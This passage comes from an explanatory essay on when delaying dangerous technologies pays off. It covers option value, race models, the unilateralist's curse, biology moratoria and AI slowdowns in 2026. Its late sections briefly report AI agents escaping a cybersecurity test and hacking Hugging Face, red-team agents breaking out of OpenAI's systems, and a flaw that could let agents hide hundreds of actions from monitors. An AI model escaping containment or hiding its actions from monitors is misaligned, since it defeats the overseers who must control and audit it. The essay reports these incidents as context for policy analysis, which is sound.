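Speeding everything up helps here, as the model predicts, because it halves the gap, but changing the order helps much more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. Ord also suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, since this changes where humanity ends up as well as how soon it gets there.

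Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of this idea in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, with the d also standing for decentralized and democratic. He wants developers to concentrate on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, better vaccines and secure software. Strong defences would also reduce the need for the universal surveillance Bostrom describes. Developers can start without a treaty, so the proposal is easier to put into practice than a worldwide ban.

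Buterin's approach works only where a good defence exists, and Bostrom thinks there may be none against nuclear weapons. Funding defence also doesn't stop a company or government from developing the dangerous technology, which it might do because it expects a rival to develop it anyway.

### Telling protection from danger

Air filters and protective masks make epidemics less dangerous and are of little use for starting one. Other advances are much harder to classify as safe or dangerous, because the knowledge that protects people can also help an attacker. A scientist may need to find out how a virus could become more infectious in order to prepare a vaccine, and someone else could use the results to make that virus.

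A defence can also make war more likely by reducing the risk of striking first. In the earlier arms-race example, a country lost 100 if its rival struck it, and only 10 if it struck first and the rival could not retaliate. When the rival could retaliate, striking first was never better than waiting. Suppose the country builds a missile shield that could not stop a full attack but has an 80% chance of stopping the weaker retaliation after a first strike. Its expected loss from striking first falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. It then does better by striking first whenever it thinks the chance of being struck if it waits is above 28%.

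A funder can reduce risk without sorting every project correctly. If speeding up a protective project removes one unit of risk and speeding up a dangerous one by mistake adds two, the funder reduces risk overall if more than two-thirds of its choices are right. That accuracy may be achievable for masks and air filters, but much less so for basic research, whose uses may appear only decades later. Economists have only begun to study whether faster progress makes the world safer. Philip Trammell is now working on how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect the risk of catastrophe, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

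## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

A funder who can't tell whether a project will protect people or endanger them may do better to wait and find out, and so may a society deciding whether to build a dangerous technology. If building is irreversible, anything people learn afterwards comes too late to affect the choice. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

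### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed how to measure this value, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of wild land. The owner can develop it now, or leave it alone and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent, and the owner won't know how much the wild land is worth until the second period.

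An owner who waits to learn more can develop the land if it turns out to be worth little and preserve it if it turns out to be worth a lot. Many analysts, including Fisher by his own account, used to miss this advantage because they replaced the unknown future value with its average. The option value of waiting is the expected result of choosing after learning, minus the expected result of the best choice made beforehand. It is never negative, because an owner who learns more can still do what they would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it gives people who only maximize expected utility a reason for caution. Sunstein's Irreversible Harm principle relies on the same reasoning.

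In the worked example, not building is worth 100, success 110 and disaster 0. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the technology is fatal. Building now is worth 0.95 × 110 = 104.5, which is more than 100, so it passes the ordinary test. But suppose people could wait one period, at a cost of 1, and then learn the truth. They would build if the technology was safe and refuse if it was fatal, so waiting is worth

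0.95 × 110 + 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 108.5.

Waiting is therefore better, even though building now is better than never building. The option value is 5, and the loss from delay is only 1. If waiting reveals the truth only with probability q, and people build as planned when it doesn't, the expected gain is 5q, so waiting is worthwhile only if q is above 20%.

The gain also depends on how likely disaster seemed beforehand:

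| Chance that the technology is fatal | Best choice without learning | Gain from learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Build | 0.1 |
| 1% | Build | 1 |
| 5% | Build | 5 |
| 9.1% | Either | 9.1 |
| 20% | Do not build | 8 |
| 90% | Do not build | 1 |

Learning more is most valuable at the break-even risk, where building and not building are equally good. If waiting reduces the payoff by 1, it is worthwhile for any risk between 1% and 90%, so people who disagree about building can still agree to wait. Without the option to wait, an expert who puts the risk at 5% would build and one who puts it at 20% would refuse, but both should prefer to learn more first. Waiting makes the second expert more likely to build, because by that expert's estimate there is an 80% chance that the technology will turn out to be safe. An expert who puts the risk at 0.1% would still build at once.

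### What makes information worth waiting for?

The OECD explains that a delay has this kind of value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If engineers could repair a failure, so that it was worth 90 instead of 0, building now would be worth 109, slightly more than the 108.5 from waiting. With a 5% chance of failure, waiting is better only if a failure would be worth less than 80.

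Information also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose a safety test gives a warning for 30% of fatal technologies and 20% of safe ones. After a warning, the risk rises from 5% to about 7.3%, which is still below the break-even risk of 9.1%. People would build regardless of the result, so the test is worthless even if it is free. A better test might give a warning for 80% of fatal technologies and 10% of safe ones. The risk would then be about 30% after a warning and 1.2% without one. Waiting for this test, again at a cost of 1, is worth about 106.6, compared with 104.5 for building now.

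If disaster is worth −1,000 instead of 0, the break-even risk falls to about 0.9%. A clean result from the better test still leaves a 1.2% risk, so people should refuse to build whatever the result, and the test is worthless again. The worse the possible disaster, the more reliable the information must be to justify building.

In these examples, waiting lets people learn how dangerous the technology already is. The m/(m + r) rule for launch dates is based on a different reason to wait, that safety research makes the technology less dangerous.

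### When better information calls for less caution

Arrow and Fisher's argument works well for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to develop a piece of land. But governments often have to decide how much of something to allow. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the harm depends on the total amount people have used. They compare two societies that face the same danger. One expects better scientific evidence before its next decision, and the other expects none. Expecting better evidence is not always a reason for the first society to use less of the product while it waits.

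A society that expects evidence will make better choices later, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices now. But its future is also more variable, because it will use much more of the product after good news and much less after bad news. People who save more when their future becomes less certain, a tendency economists call prudence, will respond by holding back now. Gollier and colleagues find that better information calls for more caution now only if prudence is more than twice as strong as aversion to risk.

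For the standard utility functions in the models of Weitzman and Jones, this means η, the measure of risk aversion, must be below 1. At exactly 1, the prospect of better evidence doesn't change how much caution is warranted, and above 1 it calls for less. Weitzman's suggested value of 2 is therefore too high, as are the values of 2 and 3 in Jones's cautious cases. The evidence does little to settle the value of η, since Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100.

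Irreversibility is a separate reason to use less now, because if bad news comes, people are less likely to wish they could remove some of what they have already released. In a simulation with η at 0.5, better information reduces early use from 10 units to 4 if people can undo it, and to less than 2 if they can't. With η at 2, the two effects conflict, and more information can raise or lower early use.

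Gollier and Treich later concluded in *Option Value and Precaution* that using expected learning to justify stronger precautions now "has a weak economic basis". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, finds that irreversibility justifies restraint more widely than economists had recognized, though not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. These doubts matter most for decisions about how widely to use a product whose harm builds up gradually. They do not affect the worked example, where the choice is whether to build at all and the loss is total.

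### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Governments can also introduce a technology in one industry at a time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this approach for a technology, such as AI, that improves faster than the one it replaces. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it will be unable to go back to the old one. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. In the model, the best policy is to begin with the industries where the damage would be smallest, then gradually add the others.

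In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening, and if it does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage is between one and five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the new technology cannot switch back to the old one, which improves by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to new technologies that improve by 2.6% and 3.8% a year.

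| Years without a disaster | Chance of a future disaster | Industries using the 2.6% technology | Industries using the 3.8% technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Society should start adopting the faster-improving technology slightly earlier, but take almost 60 years to adopt it everywhere, compared with about 40 for the slower-improving one. This is partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so faster improvement also makes the damage from a permanent mistake grow faster.

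A year's delay also gives up a smaller share of a technology's benefits if the technology improves faster. Assuming a discount rate of 4%, one year's output is about 1.4% of the total value of a technology that improves by 2.6% a year, but only 0.2% of the value of one that improves by 3.8%.

The result reverses if the damage in an industry would be smaller than the technology's output there, and faster improvement is then a reason to adopt the technology sooner. The calculation requires the technology to improve more slowly than people discount the future, so at a 4% discount rate it doesn't apply to the 10% growth in Jones's examples. Society survives the disaster in this model, and some industries recover completely, so the model is a better guide to the spread of disinformation or cyberattacks than to extinction.

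In this model, private companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore some of the harm to others. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that does great damage to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by letting low-damage industries adopt the technology when they choose and making the others wait until a set date.

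Faster progress can be a reason to wait even when a technology is not dangerous. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to install AI systems. A company that expects much better systems soon may prefer to wait or run a small pilot, especially if parts of the system it installs today would be hard to replace.

### Learning only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that nobody can discover a harm until people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

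Suppose that full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods that count equally, but does 50 of damage in each period if the technology is harmful. If nobody could learn anything, people should adopt it only if the chance that it is harmful is below 20%. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period under Gans's assumptions.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
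|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the chance of harm is 22%, full adoption has an expected loss of 1 in the first period. If people can withdraw the technology, that loss is worth accepting because there is a 78% chance that the technology will prove safe and bring another 10 in the second period, which makes the expected total 6.8. If they can't withdraw it, full adoption has an expected loss of 1 in each period, but a trial covering 44% of uses has a small expected gain. When the chance of harm is 15%, people would adopt the technology even without learning more, but if they can't withdraw it, it is better to hold some of it back at first.

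Whether people must use a technology before we can learn its effects depends on the technology. Gans accepts that "lab learning", his name for learning without adoption, works for products such as medicines and building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in ordinary use. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* therefore recommends running more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than pausing.

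This is good advice for harms that start small. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, where people can observe some damage and then respond. Learning through use doesn't help if the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself. In another model, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand, but liability cannot compensate anyone if the harm is extinction.

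### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a dilemma for regulators in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can easily change or stop it, but they know too little about its effects to tell whether they should. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Suppose that the chance of officials understanding a technology rises by 10 percentage points a year, while their chance of still being able to control it falls from 100% by 10 points a year. If the two are independent, the chance that officials can make an informed decision and enforce it is:

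| Year | Understand it | Can still control it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Even at the best moment, the chance is only one in four. If officials could slow the loss of control to 5 points a year, the chance of both in year 9 would rise to about 50%. They might do this by licensing only a few operators, requiring a way to shut systems down, or keeping older alternatives working. Such measures preserve option value without stopping the technology.

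*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, applies similar reasoning to AI. Regulating early may stifle useful work or lock in bad rules, but regulators who wait too long may lose their chance. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to start now to build the ability to regulate AI, before they know exactly which rules they will need. This seems sensible whether people expect AI to be safe or dangerous, although that ability costs money to build and governments could misuse it.

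### Speed limits and safety research

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning through use with learning over time. In the model, a company decides in each period how far to expand an irreversible technology. The company may know more than the regulator, and may ignore some of the harm to others or keep an unusually large share of the gains. Some side effects may appear only after people have used the technology widely for a long time, so neither rapid expansion nor waiting would reveal them on its own.

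Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator should cap how far the company can expand in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. This rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The cap stops the company from expanding too fast. If the company chooses to stay below it, the rest of society would want it to hold back too, because the company is the less cautious of the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it.

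They also wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. This is evidence that people can learn from using a technology, but it does not show that a pause would have been a mistake given what people knew in 2023. In the worked example, waiting is the better choice beforehand, even though the technology turns out to be safe 95% of the time and waiting then loses 1 and gains nothing.

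The value of a delay can also depend on whether researchers use the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who promises to limit the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe to about 1% and the total delay to 12 months. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Under his central assumption, this would take at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety. Development could take at most 30 months, including the delay. If safety research were less than about 57% as productive as he assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

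One of Gan's plans starts with safety research alone and then follows the normal development path. Computing power grows so quickly in the scenario that a company starting a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety. At the lowest safety productivity for which one version of the plan keeps both promises, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures illustrate how much safety productivity could matter, but they are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and many of the other numbers also rest on the group's judgement.

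### Conditions for a useful delay

A delay for the sake of learning is worthwhile when four conditions hold:

1. **The harm is irreversible.** If people can withdraw the technology and repair the damage, they can often learn more cheaply by using it.
2. **Waiting yields information.** If Bethe was right about atmospheric ignition, delaying the Trinity test would have taught the physicists little more about that danger.
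3. **The information would change the decision.** A government that would build whatever a safety test showed has nothing to gain by waiting for the result.
4. **The cost of waiting is smaller than the gain.** The cost includes the benefits people miss, as well as any deaths or other disasters that the technology would have prevented in the meantime.

For someone who would otherwise build, the gain from waiting is roughly the chance of disaster, multiplied by the chance that waiting reveals it in time, multiplied by the loss avoided. In the worked example, if waiting has a 50% chance of revealing a fatal flaw, the gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, which is more than the 1 lost by waiting. But if there is a 70% chance that someone else will build the technology in the meantime, the gain falls to 0.75, which is less than the loss from waiting.

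## Can a delay be made to hold?

Even a worthwhile delay can fail if others do not wait. Competitors may hurry because they fear losing, even if all would prefer a slower pace. A delay can also fail without competition if one of many groups misjudges the danger and goes ahead.

### Racing with fewer precautions

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a technological race in their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out their model. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI first. Each team has a capability c, the speed at which it could work without precautions. It also chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, whichever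 one causes it.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and each values its own safe victory at 1 and the other's at 0. If the leader's capability is 0.3 higher, it can choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and be sure of winning. At any higher level, the other team could overtake it by taking no precautions, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. If each team valued the other's safe victory at 0.5, the follower would have less reason to skip precautions. The leader could then raise its safety level to about 0.6, reducing the risk to 40%.

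Adding teams makes a close race more likely. The table gives the average chance of disaster when teams value only their own victory and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and some maximum.

| Teams | Maximum capability 1 | Maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and a maximum capability of 1, the average risk is 67% if everyone's capability is public, but 50% if neither team knows even its own. Teams that discover they are in a close race cut their precautions severely. Inspectors may therefore do more good by reporting on a developer's precautions than on its progress.

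*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a catastrophe, however large, may not stop a race if the catastrophe would harm all the competitors. Suppose a country believes that if it hesitates, its rival will immediately launch an equally risky system. The country then faces the same chance of catastrophe either way, so only the advantage of winning affects its choice.

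This reasoning can fail if waiting reduces the risk even slightly. If winning is worth 10 units more than losing, and waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the country should wait whenever a catastrophe would do it more than 1,000 units of harm. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

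### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten well-meaning groups could each carry out an experiment that is in fact too dangerous. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the experiment safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 65%. With one group it would be 10%, and with fifty it would be more than 99%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares it to an auction, where the winner often pays too much because they valued the item more than everyone else did.

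Groups can reduce the problem by deferring to each other. If they acted only when at least six of the ten judged the experiment safe, the chance of wrongly proceeding would fall to about one in 6,800. But if every group had a veto, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a safe experiment dangerous, at least one would block it 65% of the time.

Both figures assume independent errors, but real groups read the same papers and share assumptions. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of wrongly proceeding would be only 10%, and voting would not lower it.

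*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that groups can largely escape the curse by allowing for it. Suppose the experiment is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of ten groups has a 90% chance of judging it correctly. A group that judges it safe should be 90% confident. But if that group learns that the other nine disagree, the chance that it is right falls to about one in 43 million. Even a group that hasn't heard from the others can reason this way, because its decision makes a difference only if all the others hold back.

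*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not support a general rule of conformity. People who acted without permission have often been right, and society could usually correct those who were wrong. That is a good reason to limit the rule to irreversible actions.

### Will a rival build it anyway?

Developers often defend their work by saying that a rival will build the technology anyway. In the original worked example, not building is worth 100, success 110 and disaster 0. Suppose, with these values, that a careful developer would run a 10% risk of disaster and its rival a 20% risk.

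| What happens | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 100 |
| The careful developer builds, and the rival stops | 99 |
| Only the rival builds | 88 |
| Both build, and each adds its own risk | 79.2 |

If building first would stop the rival, the careful developer should build if it thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that the rival would otherwise do so. But if the rival will build regardless, a second project only adds a second risk. Taken literally, "they will build it anyway" is then a reason to hold back, unless the careful developer's system would protect people from the rival's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

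By starting work, the developer could also lead a rival to build when it probably would not have otherwise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence makes opponents more likely to race. In the example, if the rival has only a 5% chance of building when the developer holds back, holding back is worth 99.4, slightly more than building first.

The claim is an excuse if the people making it would carry on even after learning it was false. Fear of a German bomb was the original reason for the Manhattan Project. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its attempt, he left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. A sincere developer should want to find out what its rival is doing and welcome an agreement that would bind them both.

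### Three cases from biology

Biologists have held back from dangerous work several times, for different reasons and with different results.

| Case | What people held back from | How long | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments that joined genes from different organisms | July 1974 to February 1975, with some limits until new rules in June 1976 | How to match containment to danger |
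| Gain-of-function research | New US government funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | Little about the viruses, but officials created a review procedure |
| Mirror life | Creating bacteria out of mirror-image molecules | Since December 2024 | Too early to tell |

In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers worldwide to stop certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 150 people met the following February at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them from the late 1970s as tests showed less danger than feared.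 The moratorium was easier to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and everyone knew a meeting was coming.

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. The American pause followed a series of accidents at government laboratories. It stopped 21 projects, although officials later exempted ten. It did not apply to privately funded research or to research in other countries. The government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, but when the pause ended, scientists still disagreed about both.

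In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. He also suspended such funding elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy, which was due in 120 days. They missed the deadline, so the suspension lasted longer than planned.

Many molecules of life exist in two mirror-image forms, and organisms generally use only one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognize "mirror bacteria" made from the opposite forms, and that natural predators might not eat them. They asked researchers not to create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group thought the technology was at least a decade away, so few people have had to give up much, and nobody knows whether the restraint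 will last once mirror bacteria are easy to create.

### How far can these cases be trusted?

Lists of successful restraint leave out the cases where restraint failed. In one such case, He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, three years after the organizers of an international summit called such a step irresponsible. Most scientists in the field had held back, but it took only one to break the restraint, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

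Some failures also look like successes to outsiders for years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme and kept it going for about two decades.

The biological cases also had modest commercial stakes. Genentech, the first major company to use recombinant DNA, opened in 1976, after the moratorium ended. And since the feared disasters might never have happened anyway, the cases show that people can sometimes stop, but not that stopping prevented anything. They are weak evidence about a technology that companies and governments expect to bring them great wealth and power.

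### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate pause. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

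The same month, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries continue to develop AI openly.

Companies have also slowed down on their own. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

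| Company | What it held back | How long | Purpose or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | Found and fixed unknown security flaws |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment (making the model behave as intended) |

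OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company then told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its systems, and they succeeded by using flaws in widely used software and OpenAI's own mistakes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The pause lasted only 11 days, but it produced information that changed what the company did.

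Outsiders could check little of this. The Standard's *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked when its August slowdown began. In October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

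*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress across the industry. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a view close to Bostrom's advice to pause late. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

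The US government has refused to require a slowdown. Trump said on September 29 that he "will never stifle the growth" of AI. He agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents, but The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) quotes him as asking why he would want to do anything when the United States was ahead. In the race model, a large lead is a reason for more caution, because the leader can take more precautions and still win. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

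David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He is right that a company can delay its own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but it cannot delay anyone else's. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's delay, notes that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18.

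At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legal speed limits. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling the six-week training delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

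In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic speeds up the race by trying to lead it. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks a leading company can better persuade others to adopt its safety practices. Leading reduces the total risk only if those practices spread widely enough to make up for the lost time.

### How a pause can backfire

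A delay can let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose a delay would reduce a careful developer's risk from 10% to 8%, but might let a rival whose risk is 20% launch first. If the chance of the rival launching first is above about 17%, the delay increases the total risk.

Capability can also build up during a pause and appear suddenly afterwards. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. A ban on large AI training runs could end in a similar way if companies kept buying chips. If the available computing power doubled every six months, it would grow 16-fold during a two-year ban. A developer could then skip the intermediate systems that researchers might have learned from. Limits on how quickly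 training runs could grow after the pause would reduce this danger.

A government that takes emergency powers to enforce a pause may keep them. In 1979 President Carter declared a national emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. The hostages went home in January 1981, but later presidents renewed the emergency for more than four decades. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei's plan includes ways to control AI but not the officials who could shut it down. A law can reduce this danger by making the powers expire unless the legislature votes to renew them, but a frightened legislature may renew them without much thought.

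### What a delay needs in order to hold

A delay is much easier to keep when few people can break it. Suppose each participant has an independent 5% chance of breaking the agreement each year. The chance that everybody keeps it is:

| Participants | For one year | For five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | Practically zero |

An agreement to delay is harder to keep when it has more participants or must last longer. Only a few companies can now train the most advanced AI models, but that number could grow as computing becomes cheaper. Even a small group may have legal trouble making an agreement, because American competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to grant an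 exemption.

Participants also need to be able to check whether others are keeping the agreement. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect. It allowed underground tests, partly because instruments could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Large AI training runs are hard to hide because they use big data centres, but a company can improve its software without any visible change to its buildings. Experiments on a virus can take place in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

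Where activity is hard to see from outside, inspectors need access, and breaking the agreement has to carry a penalty. If a participant would gain 10 by cheating unnoticed and lose 30 if caught, complying is the better choice only when the chance of getting caught is above 25%. Inspectors also have to detect cheating before the cheater finishes. If a company could complete a dangerous system in three months, an annual inspection would usually come too late.

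The participants should agree in advance on what will end the delay. If it simply ends on a set date, developers can wait for that date without making anything safer. If it ends only when a condition is met, and the condition is impossible to meet, the delay becomes a permanent ban, and people who accepted a temporary one have a reason to leave. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which AI developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause then. The same kind of test could determine when work resumes. For example, developers could restart training once independent evaluators had tried to break the new safeguards and failed. If nobody had met that condition by a fixed date, the participants would review it.
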